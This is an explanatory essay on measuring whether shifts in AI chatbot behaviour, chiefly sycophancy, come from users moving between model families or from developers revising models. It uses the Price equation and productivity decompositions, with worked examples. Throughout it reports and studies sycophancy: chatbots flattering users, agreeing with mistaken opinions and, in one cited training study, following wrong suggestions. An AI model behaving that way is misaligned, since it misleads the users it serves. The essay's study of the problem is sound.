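# Measuring how much AI behavior changes through shifts in usage and how much through model revision

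## What are the two ways in which the behavior of deployed AI can change?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude often flatter their users by agreeing with mistaken opinions or praising weak work. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. Suppose that over one year the replies people receive become less sycophantic on average. Users may have moved to chatbots that were already less sycophantic, or they may have kept using the same chatbots while developers retrained the underlying models. Either change would lower the average, so we can't tell from the average alone which one happened.

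Both kinds of change are under way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the GPT-5 models, describes a revision meant to reduce sycophancy. By May 2025 OpenAI had rolled back a newly deployed version of GPT-4o, an earlier model, because it was sycophantic. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052 (lower is better). People who kept using ChatGPT through the change got a less sycophantic model without choosing it.

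Meanwhile, usage has moved between companies. According to El Destape's *¿ChatGPT o Gemini?*, the web-analytics firm Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT's share of browser visits to AI assistants fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026, while Gemini's rose from 13.6% to 25% and Claude's from 2.3% to 9.6%. If the three assistants differ in sycophancy, a shift of that size changes how sycophantic the average reply is, even if no developer revises a model.

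### Scores, shares and the average

A *trait* is a behavior scored by a fixed test, such as the percentage of test prompts that get a sycophantic reply. The test has to stay fixed because people's questions change too. If users asked for fewer opinions on their own poetry next year, they would receive less flattery from the same models. In OpenAI's early trials on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent under gpt-5-main than under GPT-4o for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users. Both groups had the same change of model, so the gap between them may come from differences in what they type, or from noise, since OpenAI calls the measurement preliminary.

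The *usage share* of a model, or of a family of models, is the fraction of all counted use that goes to it. The share depends on what is counted, which can be conversations, users, or tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Similarweb's 56.4% for ChatGPT covers browser visits only. The marketing agency Graphite, using Similarweb data but including mobile apps, gives ChatGPT 81.4% for July to September 2026, as *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports. Gemini's share is 25% on the browser count and 5% on Graphite's. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the OECD.AI team counts unique visitors instead of visits and leaves out companies that build a model into their own software.

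The *usage-weighted mean* is the sum of each model's trait score multiplied by its usage share. With shares *w* and scores *z*, it is *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … over all the models in use. Suppose the score is the percentage of test prompts that get a sycophantic reply. Model family A starts with 70% of usage and a score of 30%, and family B has the other 30% of usage and a score of 10%.

| Case | A's share | A's score | B's share | B's score | Usage-weighted mean |
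|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 70% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 24% |
| Only usage moves | 30% | 30% | 70% | 10% | 16% |
| Only the models change | 70% | 19% | 30% | 9% | 16% |
| Both happen | 30% | 19% | 70% | 9% | 12% |

The shift in usage alone lowers the mean by eight percentage points, from 24% to 16%. The revision alone does the same, so the change in the mean is not enough to tell which one happened. When both happen, the mean falls by 12 points, less than the 16 that the separate effects add up to, because much of Family A's usage had moved away by the end of the year and could not benefit from that family's larger revision. The four-point difference is the *cross term*, and different methods attribute it differently.

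A *version* is one released model with fixed weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. A *lineage* is a series of versions treated as one unit, usually a model family. OpenAI's system card has a table of these successions, from the largest models to the smallest, in which gpt-5-main follows GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking follows the reasoning model o3. A name alone doesn't identify a version, since the version that OpenAI rolled back and the one that stayed in service were both called GPT-4o. Behavior can also change while the weights stay fixed. In 2025 OpenAI also adjusted GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. OpenAI judges that such edits change behavior less than further training does, but they still change a lineage's trait score.

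A later model revision can also reverse the effect of an earlier one. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, with no significant difference between the oldest and the newest. Comparing only those two would miss that users of Gemini 2.5 had a measurably more sycophantic model. These scores and OpenAI's come from different tests on different scales, so they can't be combined in one weighted mean.

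### Variational and transformational change

Evolutionary biology has names for the two routes, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin proposed in an essay that he later reprinted in a book with the ecologist Richard Levins. *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin, 1983) argues that Darwin's theory differed in form from every earlier theory of historical change.

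The earlier theories were *transformational*, meaning that the whole changes because each member changes. On Lamarck's account, the necks of giraffes grew longer because each giraffe stretched to reach the treetops. Lewontin's modern example is the population of stars, which evolves because every star passes through the same stages, from the main sequence to red giant to white dwarf. He put Marx's stages of history in the same class, along with Freud's and Piaget's theories of mental development, in which each stage is a precondition of the next.

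Darwin's theory was *variational*. The members of a population differ from the start, and the population's make-up changes as some types persist and others disappear, even though no individual member changes. Lewontin added that, as far as anyone knew, the evolution of living organisms was the only historical process with this form.

If users leave a flattering model family for a less flattering one, and neither family changes, the change is variational in Lewontin's sense, and it has happened outside biology. If developers retrain both families instead, the change is transformational. This distinction is useful for asking whether AI evolves. If traits spread because the models that carry them win users, a sizeable part of the change should be variational. If nearly all the change came from retraining, we would look to developers' decisions for an explanation, though developers may be reacting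 to the same users.

GPT-5's revision is an imperfect fit for the transformational category in one respect. In the transformational theories that Lewontin describes, the forces that drive change are inside the thing that changes, and the outside world does little more than start the process. GPT-5 changed because OpenAI picked out a trait and trained against it. The revision can still be called transformational because the lineage's own score changed, but the term should not imply that the change came from within.

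The label also depends on whether the members are taken to be versions or lineages. The replacement of GPT-4o by gpt-5-main looks variational if the members are versions, since one variant drops out and another takes over its users, but it is a transformation if the members are lineages. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) takes whole trained models and model lineages together as the evolving entities, and treats the training of a single model as development. The split discussed here requires choosing between the two. A version's weights never change after release, so an analyst who counts versions will find almost no transformation.

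### Sorting

Lewontin described the variational process as a "sorting-out". In *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection* (1986), the paleontologists Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould defined "sorting" more strictly, as differential birth and death among the varying members of a population. Sorting in this sense only describes which members did better. Selection is a causal process and one possible cause of sorting.

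They insisted on this because genes, organisms and species can all do better or worse than their rivals, and sorting at one of these levels may be a side effect of something that happens at another. A species might spread, for example, because of selection among the organisms within it. Direct selection on the entities themselves is therefore only one of many possible explanations for their success.

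For deployed AI, gains and losses of usage share take the place of births and deaths. ChatGPT's loss of share to Gemini is sorting, whether or not sycophancy had any part in it. Google can steer people to Gemini through Android and Google Search, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, and that has nothing to do with how Gemini treats their opinions. Usage can also shift between models within ChatGPT without users choosing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, an automatic router decided which model would answer, based on factors such as the type and complexity of the conversation. On OpenAI's sycophancy test, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, so a router that sent more traffic to gpt-5-thinking would slightly lower the average.

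The two parts of the change in the usage-weighted mean have neutral names. The *sorting term* is the part that comes from shifts in usage share between lineages, whatever caused them. The *within-lineage term* is the part that comes from lineages changing their own scores. *Selection for a trait* is a stronger claim, because it means that the trait itself caused the shift in share.

### Has anyone made the estimate?

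This way of dividing up a change in an average predates deployed AI. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to its members' unequal reproductive success and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. Economists do something similar with productivity, since an industry's average productivity can rise because firms become more efficient or because efficient firms produce a larger share of the output.

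As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of the change in deployed AI's behavior comes from shifts in usage and how much from model revision. This is based on a lack of preprints, so a trade report could still contain a figure. An AI company could also have made a private estimate for its own models, although it would lack its competitors' usage records. A handful of studies each have some of the parts needed for an estimate.

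In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) computed something close to a usage-weighted mean. They tested how often 24 models refuse requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. For some results, they weighted each model by its share of the group's requests over 30 days on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. With those weights, models refused less often in US–China pairings when the party losing power was on the US side than when it was on the Chinese side. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, carried 40% of the weight, so revising it alone could shift the average. But the weights cover only one period, so the results don't show a change over time that could be divided between shifts in usage and model revision.

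*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines the growing use in science, between 2023 and June 2026, of models whose weights anyone can download. It separates growth within groups of papers, defined by whether they had Chinese-linked authors, from change in the mix of groups. This is the right form of calculation, but it measures the adoption of a kind of model, not how the models behave. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) follows lines of descent on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Models adapted from a parent tended to list fewer languages than the parent did, and the lists drifted toward English. These are changes from parent to child, which a within-lineage term needs, but they concern the languages a model lists, not the replies people get.

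In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply the Price equation to sycophancy within the training of a single model. Their population consists of prompt-reply pairs, and training makes some pairs more probable and others less. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included another person's suggested answer, and they rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Sycophancy rose although it was not rewarded directly, and the sum of the Price estimates closely matched the measured rise.

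Soubki and colleagues call this part of the equation "selection", which is reasonable when the population consists of replies. If a developer had released the trained model as the next version of its family, all of that selection would count toward the within-lineage term, because no user would have switched to another family.

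## How does the Price equation separate the two?

The Price equation splits the change in any weighted mean into two sums, which always add up to the whole change. For deployed AI, that mean is the usage-weighted mean of a trait.

George Price worked in evolutionary genetics, but *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) presented his genetic result as one application of "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general". *Extension of Covariance Selection Mathematics* (Price, 1972) stated the equation more abstractly and showed how to apply it again within groups. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) calls that presentation rather cryptic. Frank, an evolutionary biologist, found an unpublished manuscript by Price among the papers of the biologist W. D. Hamilton and had it published in 1995. The manuscript describes selection as a relation between any two sets whose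 members an analyst can match up.

One of Price's examples in the manuscript is a shopper who picks the good apples from a grocer's stock. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) works through this example with three apples, whose quality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5. The shopper takes only the best one, so the average in her basket is 0.9. If she also bruised every apple while choosing, lowering each one's quality by 0.05, the basket's average is 0.85. Her choice added 0.4 and the bruising took away 0.05. Apples in a shop have no offspring, so each apple in the basket counts as its own descendant. A model family that stays in use from one year to the next can be treated the same way.

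### From the weighted mean to two terms

As before, *w* is a family's usage share and *z* is its score, both now taken at the start of a period. A prime marks the values at the end, Δ means a change from start to end, and Σ means adding up over all the families. With *z̄* for the usage-weighted mean, the change in the mean is

Δ*z̄* = Σ*w*′*z*′ − Σ*wz*

Now consider a mean that combines the ending shares with the starting scores, Σ*w*′*z*. This is the average we would see at the end if usage had moved exactly as it did and no family had changed its behavior. Adding it and subtracting it again leaves the total as it was:

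Δ*z̄* = (Σ*w*′*z* − Σ*wz*) + (Σ*w*′*z*′ − Σ*w*′*z*)

Inside the left-hand brackets only the shares differ, and inside the right-hand brackets only the scores differ. The expression therefore simplifies to

Δ*z̄* = Σ(Δ*w* × *z*) + Σ(*w*′ × Δ*z*)

The left-hand sum is the sorting term, which multiplies each family's change in share by its starting score. The right-hand sum is the within-lineage term, which multiplies each family's change in score by its ending share.

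Suppose three model families from three different developers have the following usage shares and sycophancy scores, with the scores again in percent.

| Family | Share | Score | Sorting | Within-lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 → 0.3 | 20 → 12 | −0.2 × 20 = −4.0 | 0.3 × −8 = −2.4 |
| B | 0.3 → 0.4 | 10 → 9 | 0.1 × 10 = +1.0 | 0.4 × −1 = −0.4 |
| C | 0.2 → 0.3 | 5 → 6 | 0.1 × 5 = +0.5 | 0.3 × 1 = +0.3 |
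| All | 1 → 1 | 14 → 9 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The mean starts at 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 and ends at 3.6 + 3.6 + 1.8 = 9. With the ending shares and the starting scores, the mean would be 6 + 4 + 1.5 = 11.5. Shifts in usage therefore account for the fall from 14 to 11.5, and changes within the families account for the fall from 11.5 to 9, though the two falls are equal only by coincidence.

The within-lineage term uses ending shares because a revision affects only the usage that a family still has, as in the earlier two-family example. *The generalized Price equation* (Frank and Godsoe, 2020) gives the same reason in general terms, stating that the effect of changed measurements depends on the make-up of the altered population. Using ending shares includes the cross term in the within-lineage term, so economists who weight revisions by starting shares get a different split.

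A family's ending share is the share of use that goes to that same family, even if its score has changed. If Family B's score rose to 20, its users would still count as B's, not A's. In Mann's example, a child who grows to 170 cm but has a 160 cm parent counts as a descendant of the 160 cm group.

A mistake in the matching would not show up in the total. If an analyst swapped the ending figures of Families A and B, the mean would still fall by 5 points, but sorting would be −1.5 and within-lineage change −3.5. The analyst therefore has to decide which later models continue which earlier ones before calculating either term.

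### The covariance form

Biologists usually write the equation with *fitness* in place of changes in share. A model family's fitness is its ending share of usage divided by its starting share, which equals its growth in usage relative to the average growth. Biologists write fitness as *w*, but *w* already stands for usage share here, so fitness is *f*. Family A has a fitness of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, Family B has 1.33 and Family C has 1.5. The average fitness, weighted by starting shares, is always 1.

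A family's change in share is then *w*(*f* − 1), and its ending share is *wf*. Putting these into the two sums gives

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*, *z*) + E(*f*Δ*z*)

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is negative if families with high scores tend to have low growth. E is the average, weighted by starting shares, of each family's fitness multiplied by its change in score.

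To calculate the covariance, take each family's starting share and multiply it by the distance of its fitness from 1 and the distance of its score from the starting mean of 14:

- Family A: 0.5 × (0.6 − 1) × (20 − 14) = −1.2
- Family B: 0.3 × (1.33 − 1) × (10 − 14) = −0.4
- Family C: 0.2 × (1.5 − 1) × (5 − 14) = −0.9

The sum is −2.5, the same sorting term as before. The other term also stays at −2.5 because *wf* is the ending share.

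The table and the covariance form give the same total but different contributions for individual families. Families B and C both scored below the average, so their gains in users helped to pull the mean down, although the table makes them seem to push it up. The covariance form compares each family with the mean, which gives all three contributions the right sign. Its figures are therefore the ones to use for identifying the families behind a sorting term.

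Fitness can also mean raw growth in usage, not growth relative to the average. Both terms must then be divided by the average growth, as in most textbook versions of the equation. If total use doubled from 100 million to 200 million conversations, and family A grew from 50 million to 60 million, then family A's raw fitness is 1.2 and the average is 2. The covariance is now −5, and dividing by 2 gives −2.5 again. A family can therefore gain usage and still lose share, and the sorting term reflects the loss of share.

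The Price equation uses the covariance over the whole population, with each family weighted by its starting share. A spreadsheet's covariance function weights every family equally, so for these three families it would wrongly return −2.41, or −3.61 with the usual sample correction.

This calculation doesn't require knowing fitness in advance. Frank (2015), in *d'Alembert's direct and inertial forces acting on populations*, points out that we can calculate ending shares from growth rates, or growth rates from observed ending shares. A measurement of past usage does the latter. Family A's fitness of 0.6 therefore restates its loss of two-fifths of its share and doesn't show whether sycophancy drove users away.

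Biologists often keep the covariance term and drop the transmission term. This is reasonable if the trait they have chosen barely changes between parent and offspring, though Frank notes that critics have attacked applied work for the omission. The omission isn't justified for AI models, because developers revise them on purpose. In this example, it would discard half of the change.

### Splitting the second term again

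A family often has several versions in use at once, so its score is itself a weighted mean and the equation applies within the family too. The change in the family's score splits into a part due to usage moving between versions and a part due to the versions themselves behaving differently. Price introduced this recursive form in 1972, and Hamilton developed it to study selection among groups.

Suppose Family A has a large version that scores 25 and a small one that scores 15, each with half of the family's use, which gives the family its starting score of 20. By the end, 80% of the family's use goes to the small version. The developer has also rewritten the system prompt, and both versions score 5 points lower than before. Inside the family, the equation gives

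- movement between versions: (−0.3 × 25) + (0.3 × 15) = −3
- change within versions: (0.2 × −5) + (0.8 × −5) = −5

Together these two terms make up the family's fall from 20 to 12. Family A ends with 30% of all usage, so the terms contribute −0.9 and −1.5 to the change in the overall mean. If Families B and C have one version each, their changes add −0.1 to the within-version part. The overall fall of 5 points then has three parts: −2.5 from movement between families, −0.9 from movement between versions of the same family, and −1.6 from change within versions.

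The same figures split differently if the analyst treats versions as the basic units. All movement between versions then counts as sorting, even when users stay within the same family, so the sorting term grows in size to −3.4 and change within versions accounts for the remaining −1.6. Mann derives the general rule that moving the unit down a level transfers movement between the lower-level units into the sorting term.

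Collins and Gardner (2009), in *Integrating physiological, ecological and evolutionary change*, apply a three-part split of this kind to real ecological communities, dividing a community's response to a changed environment into ecological, evolutionary and physiological components. In one of their two worked examples, a microbial community's average resistance to a toxin can rise because resistant species become more common (ecological), because resistant strains spread within a species (evolutionary), or because the cells of a given strain respond to the toxin (physiological). In the other, they estimate how much carbon marine phytoplankton take up in water rich in carbon dioxide.

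These levels resemble a developer's share of usage, the mix of versions the developer has in service, and change within a single version, such as a new system prompt. The resemblance is weakest at the middle level. Microbial strains spread by outgrowing each other, but a developer can retire a version overnight and move everyone to its successor, so for AI the middle component would often reflect a company's decision.

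Collins and Gardner report that, because the components add up to the total change, the split can rule out some explanations of how a community changed and show where data are missing. An analyst of AI behavior could use it in the same way. If movement between developers contributed almost nothing to a fall in sycophancy, then competition for users could not have produced the fall by moving them from one developer to another, although it might still have influenced what developers trained for. Ecologists now have several such methods, and *Eco-evolutionary partitioning metrics* (2018) is a guide to choosing between them according to the data available.

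### Categories and other statistics

Some behaviors aren't numerical. Asked a medical question, one model might answer plainly, another might add a warning, and a third might refuse. We could number these responses 0, 1 and 2 and average them, but the result would depend on the numbering. Mann illustrates this with a child who picks only the red balls from a bin of red, green and blue ones. If red is 0, green 1 and blue 2, the average falls. Reversing the numbers makes it rise, and giving red the middle number leaves it unchanged.

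Mann's solution is to give each type a list of numbers instead of a single score, with a 1 in the position for that type and 0 everywhere else. The weighted mean of these lists is the distribution of types in the population, and the derivation goes through as before. Say Family A answers plainly, Family B adds a warning and Family C refuses, with the same shares as in the sycophancy example. The calculation then looks like this:

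| | Plain answer | Warning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sorting | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Family A starts adding warnings | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| End | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A family that sometimes warns and sometimes refuses would have fractions in its list. Mann concedes that three ordinary Price equations, one for each response type, would give the same numbers. He prefers the lists because they keep the responses together as one trait, and because selection can change a distribution without changing its average.

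That can also happen with sycophancy. Suppose Family B loses 15% of all usage, with 5% going to Family A and 10% to Family C, and nobody revises a model. At the starting scores of 20, 10 and 5, these shifts cancel out, so the sorting term is zero. More people now use the most sycophantic family and more use the least sycophantic one, but the average score stays the same.

Other statistics can't be written as a weighted mean. Frank and Godsoe extend the equation to any quantity that depends on shares and scores, including the harmonic mean and measures of diversity. They keep the same order of steps, first changing the shares while holding the scores at their starting values, then changing the scores while holding the shares at their ending values. They record how far the quantity moves at each step.

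For sycophancy, one such quantity is the number of replies per sycophantic reply, which is 1 divided by the mean rate. In the three-family example, it starts at 7.1, rises to 8.7 after the change in shares and ends at 11.1. Sorting accounts for 39% of this increase and within-lineage change for 61%, even though each accounted for half of the fall in the mean in the same data. A claim such as "half of the improvement came from users moving" therefore holds only for the statistic used to calculate it.

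### Limits of the equation

The equation describes a change that has already happened, and it can't predict the next one. If we reuse the fitness values from the example and multiply the ending shares by 0.6, 1.33 and 1.5, we get 18%, 53% and 45%, which add up to 116%. This happens because each value was relative to the average growth of its own period, and that average would be different next time. Rescaling the shares to add up to 100% would still assume that growth continues as before, and we would also need to know how developers will revise their models.

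Biologists call this lack of information for the next step *dynamic insufficiency*. Frank argues that it comes from the analyst's assumptions, not from the equation. A standard model in population genetics can predict change over many generations because it assumes more about what happens in each one. With the same assumptions, the Price equation could too.

More broadly, critics complain that the equation is true whatever the data are. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology" in a 2011 book. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank accepts the word "tautology" but replies that much of mathematics consists of finding useful ways to restate the same quantity.

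The critics' point is less serious for measurement than it sounds. The two terms have to add up to the observed change, so any error must come from the shares, the scores or the matching of families. But the critics are right that the split can't confirm a theory about why the change happened, since it would work with any numbers. Price meant the equation mainly for building theories, "rather than for numerical calculation".

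The within-lineage term can also change for reasons other than model revision, because it includes everything except shifts in share. If the researchers who run the sycophancy test graded more leniently and every score fell by one point as a result, the within-lineage term would fall by one point too, even if no model had changed.

The original equation cannot include a new family, because a new family has no starting score. A family that disappears is easy to include, since its ending share is zero and it needs no ending score. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith solved the problem of new families with an extended version, which Frank simplifies. The extended version scales the usual two terms down to the share of use that stays with existing families and adds a third term for the newcomers. Suppose a Family D enters the example, takes 10% of use from the others in proportion to their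 size, and scores 3. The existing families contribute 0.9 × −5 = −4.5 to the change in the mean, and Family D contributes 0.1 × (3 − 14) = −1.1, so the mean falls from 14 to 8.4.

Mann instead counts a newcomer's whole contribution as change from sources other than selection. This is awkward for AI because it would put users' adoption of a new company's model in the same term as the retraining of an existing model. A separate term for entry avoids this.

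Finally, a mean leaves out the total amount of use. If the 100 million conversations in the earlier example grew to 200 million while the rate of sycophancy fell from 14% to 9%, the number of sycophantic conversations would rise from 14 million to 18 million. *Foundations of ecological and evolutionary change* (2024) proposes an equation that includes changes in population size and is exact for any closed population, meaning one that nothing enters from outside.

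## Why do economists' decompositions give different answers from the same data?

Since the early 1990s, economists have tried to measure how much of an industry's productivity growth comes from firms improving and how much from more productive firms gaining market share. A firm's productivity is how much it produces from its workers, machines and materials. An industry's productivity is the mean across its firms or plants, weighted by their shares of output or employment. The problem has the same form as the one for sycophancy, with market shares in place of usage shares.

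Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, compared earlier studies and found that improvement within plants explained from 23% to 100% of the growth in multifactor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined. Some of this spread reflects real differences between the countries, years and industries studied. But economists also used different formulas, which give different results even on identical data.

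### Where the cross term goes

Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992), in *Productivity Dynamics in Manufacturing Plants*, multiplied each plant's improvement by its starting share and its change in share by its ending productivity. The Price equation instead uses ending shares for improvement and starting scores for changes in share. Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev, in a 1995 study of Israeli firms, used the average of the starting and ending values in both places. Foster and colleagues used starting values in both places, which leaves a remainder they report separately.

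Here are the four formulas applied to the three model families from the earlier example. Their usage shares went from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and their sycophancy scores went from 20, 10 and 5 to 12, 9 and 6. The mean score fell from 14 to 9.

| Method | Sorting term | Within-lineage term | Separate cross term | Sorting as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Σ(Δ*w* × *z*) = −2.5 | Σ(*w*′ × Δ*z*) = −2.5 | none | 50% |
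| Foster and colleagues | Σ(Δ*w* × *z*) = −2.5 | Σ(*w* × Δ*z*) = −4.1 | Σ(Δ*w* × Δ*z*) = +1.6 | 50% |
| Griliches and Regev | Σ(Δ*w* × average *z*) = −1.7 | Σ(average *w* × Δ*z*) = −3.3 | none | 34% |
| Baily and colleagues | Σ(Δ*w* × *z*′) = −0.9 | Σ(*w* × Δ*z*) = −4.1 | none | 18% |

The decompositions differ only in where they put the cross term of +1.6. Price's formula adds it to the within-lineage term, Baily and colleagues add it to the sorting term, and Griliches and Regev put half in each.

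Nearly all of the cross term comes from Family A, whose share of usage fell from 50% to 30% while its score fell from 20 to 12. When both of the other terms use starting values, the within-lineage term counts A's improvement as if it reached 50% of usage, although A had only 30% by the end. The sorting term counts the users who left A as leaving a model that scored 20, although A scored 12 by the end. These two terms therefore add up to a fall of 6.6 points, and the cross term adds back the 1.6 points that they count twice.

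The right placement depends on the order of events. If the users left before the developer revised the model, they left a family that scored 20, and sorting lowered the mean by 2.5. If they left after the revision, the family already scored 12, and sorting lowered the mean by only 0.9. Data from the start and end of a year don't show which happened first, and averaging the two results gives their midpoint without establishing the order.

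More frequent data bring the formulas' answers closer together. If shares and scores changed steadily over the year and an analyst applied the formulas month by month, the monthly cross terms would add up to only 0.13, and the yearly total for sorting would lie between −1.63 and −1.77 whichever formula the analyst used. Real changes are less even, because developers release revisions on particular days. Monthly data would still show which users left before a release and which left after it, except in the month of the release.

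### The cross term in US manufacturing

Foster and colleagues used plant records from the US Census of Manufactures for 1977 and 1987 to test how much the choice matters. They split productivity growth within each narrowly defined industry, then averaged the results, giving more weight to industries with more output. Multifactor productivity grew by about 10% over the decade, and output per hour worked by about 21%. "Net entry" in their results is the combined contribution of plants that opened and plants that closed.

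| Measure | Values used | Within plants | Between plants | Cross term | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor productivity | Starting | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Multifactor productivity | Averaged | 65% | 10% | none | 25% |
| Output per hour | Starting | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |
| Output per hour | Averaged | 70% | 0% | none | 30% |

For multifactor productivity, movement between existing plants either slightly reduced growth or supplied a tenth of it, depending on the formula. Baily and colleagues count the cross term as part of this movement, which would raise its share to about a quarter. They concluded that shifts in output toward high-productivity plants were very important to growth. Their data covered different years and only some industries, but some of that importance probably comes from where they put the cross term.

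The cross term is positive for multifactor productivity and negative for output per hour. Foster and colleagues suggest measurement error as one possible reason. They weighted output per hour by each plant's share of hours, so a plant that overstates its hours looks both larger and less productive than it is, and random errors of this kind create a negative cross term. For multifactor productivity, they used shares of output, so a plant that overstates its output looks both larger and more productive, which creates a positive cross term. Averaging the starting and ending values reduces the effect of both errors.

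The other reason is that the cross term can reflect a real process. The US steel industry moved from large integrated mills to small "mini-mills" in the 1970s and 1980s, and many existing plants cut jobs as they modernized. The average steel-mill worker was at a plant with 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Output per hour rose by about 30% between 1977 and 1987. The within-plant share of that rise was 93%, and the cross term was −23% because the plants that cut jobs were often the ones that improved.

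This kind of measurement error should be less of a problem in an AI study, because the score comes from a fixed test and the share comes from usage records, so a mistake in one doesn't automatically produce a mistake in the other. But Family A, which improved while it lost users, closely resembles the steel case. A developer might put more effort into revising a model because users are leaving, or users might leave because they dislike the revision. The cross term doesn't show which happened, but an analyst who merges it into another term would hide that the two changes occurred together.

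Percentages can also mislead when the total change is small, because dividing by a small number can produce huge figures. Multifactor productivity in US manufacturing grew by only 2.7% between 1977 and 1982, a period that ended in a recession. With starting values, the within-plant contribution was −9% of that growth and the cross term was 116%. With averaged values, the within-plant contribution was 49%. Output per hour grew by 2.5%, and its starting-value shares were 122% within plants, 85% between plants and −127% for the cross term. If average sycophancy barely moved over a year because two large changes offset each other, percentages of the total would be just as erratic, and the contributions in points would be easier to interpret.

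### Splitting the mean without following anyone

Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes, who studied the US telecommunications equipment industry in 1996, avoided the cross term by not following individual plants at all. Their formula splits the weighted mean at a single date:

*z̄* = *u* + Σ(*w* − 1/*n*)(*z* − *u*)

Here *n* is the number of families and *u* is their unweighted mean score. The sum is a covariance between share and score, and it is positive when families with more usage tend to have higher scores. To split a change over time, the analyst calculates *u* and the sum at each date and takes the difference in each.

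In the three-family example, the unweighted mean falls from 11.67 to 9, which accounts for 2.67 of the 5-point fall in the weighted mean. The covariance part, which is the weighted mean minus the unweighted mean, falls from 2.33 to 0 and accounts for the other 2.33 points, or 47% of the fall.

The 47% is close to Price's 50%, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose Family A's score falls from 20 to 12, the other scores stay the same and no user moves. The weighted mean falls from 14 to 10 and the unweighted mean from 11.67 to 9, so the covariance part falls by 1.33. An analyst who treated this fall as the sorting term would report a shift in usage that never happened. The covariance part measures how much usage is concentrated in high-scoring families, so it changes when a popular family is revised as well as when its users move.

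Including rarely used models can also change the result. If the original example had a fourth family with almost no usage and a constant score of 40, the weighted mean would still fall by about 5 points, but the unweighted mean would fall by only 2. The covariance part would account for the other 3, and its share of the fall would rise from 47% to 60%. For services that offer hundreds of models, the result would depend heavily on which ones the analyst includes.

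Foster and colleagues point out that the method doesn't depend on accurate records of which plants opened and closed, and that temporary shocks affect differences between plants at one date less than they affect changes over time. Researchers could therefore still use it to describe AI usage when they can't establish which models continue which earlier ones, but it can't replace a sorting term.

### New and withdrawn families

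A new family has no starting score, so the analyst has to compare its score with another value, which economists call the *reference level*. As long as the same families are present throughout, the choice of reference level doesn't affect the sorting term, because the families' changes in share add up to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every score leaves the term unchanged. When a new family arrives, the existing families together lose share, so their changes no longer add up to zero and the sorting term depends on the reference level.

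In the example's second period, families A, B and C start with shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and scores of 12, 9 and 6, so the mean is 9. Each family's score then falls by 2 points. Family D enters with a share of 0.2 and a score of 4, and the other shares shrink proportionally, to 0.24, 0.32 and 0.24. The mean falls by 2.6 to 6.4.

In *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, Melitz and Polanec (2015) compare newcomers with continuing members at the end of the period. The older methods use a single reference level for newcomers, departures and everyone else.

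| Method | Reference level | Contribution of entry | Contribution of existing families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melitz and Polanec | Existing families' mean at the end: 7 | 0.2 × (4 − 7) = −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Griliches and Regev | Average of the starting and ending means: 7.7 | 0.2 × (4 − 7.7) = −0.74 | −1.86 |
| Foster and colleagues | Starting mean: 9 | 0.2 × (4 − 9) = −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Baily and colleagues | None, which is the same as 0 | 0.2 × 4 = +0.8 | −3.4 |

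The last of these results makes no sense for this purpose. No family in use scores lower than D, yet its arrival appears to increase sycophancy, because with a reference level of 0, any new family with a score above 0 counts as raising the mean.

Without Family D, the mean at the end would have been 7 instead of 6.4, so D lowered it by 0.6, which is Melitz and Polanec's figure. The figure of −1.0 is larger because it comes from comparing D with models from the start of the period, before their developers revised them. The existing families improved by 2 points during the period, and the −1.0 includes a fifth of that improvement, or 0.4 points.

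Melitz and Polanec compare a departing family with the families that remain, using scores from the start of the period, when all of them were still in use. They illustrate both the entry and exit comparisons with an economy of identical firms. To adapt their example to sycophancy, suppose every family scores 10 at the start and 8 at the end, and a new family replaces one that had 20% of usage. The replacement doesn't change the mean, so Melitz and Polanec's formula gives zero for both entry and exit. Griliches and Regev's formula gives −0.2 for each, and the formula of Foster and colleagues gives −0.4 for entry and zero for exit.

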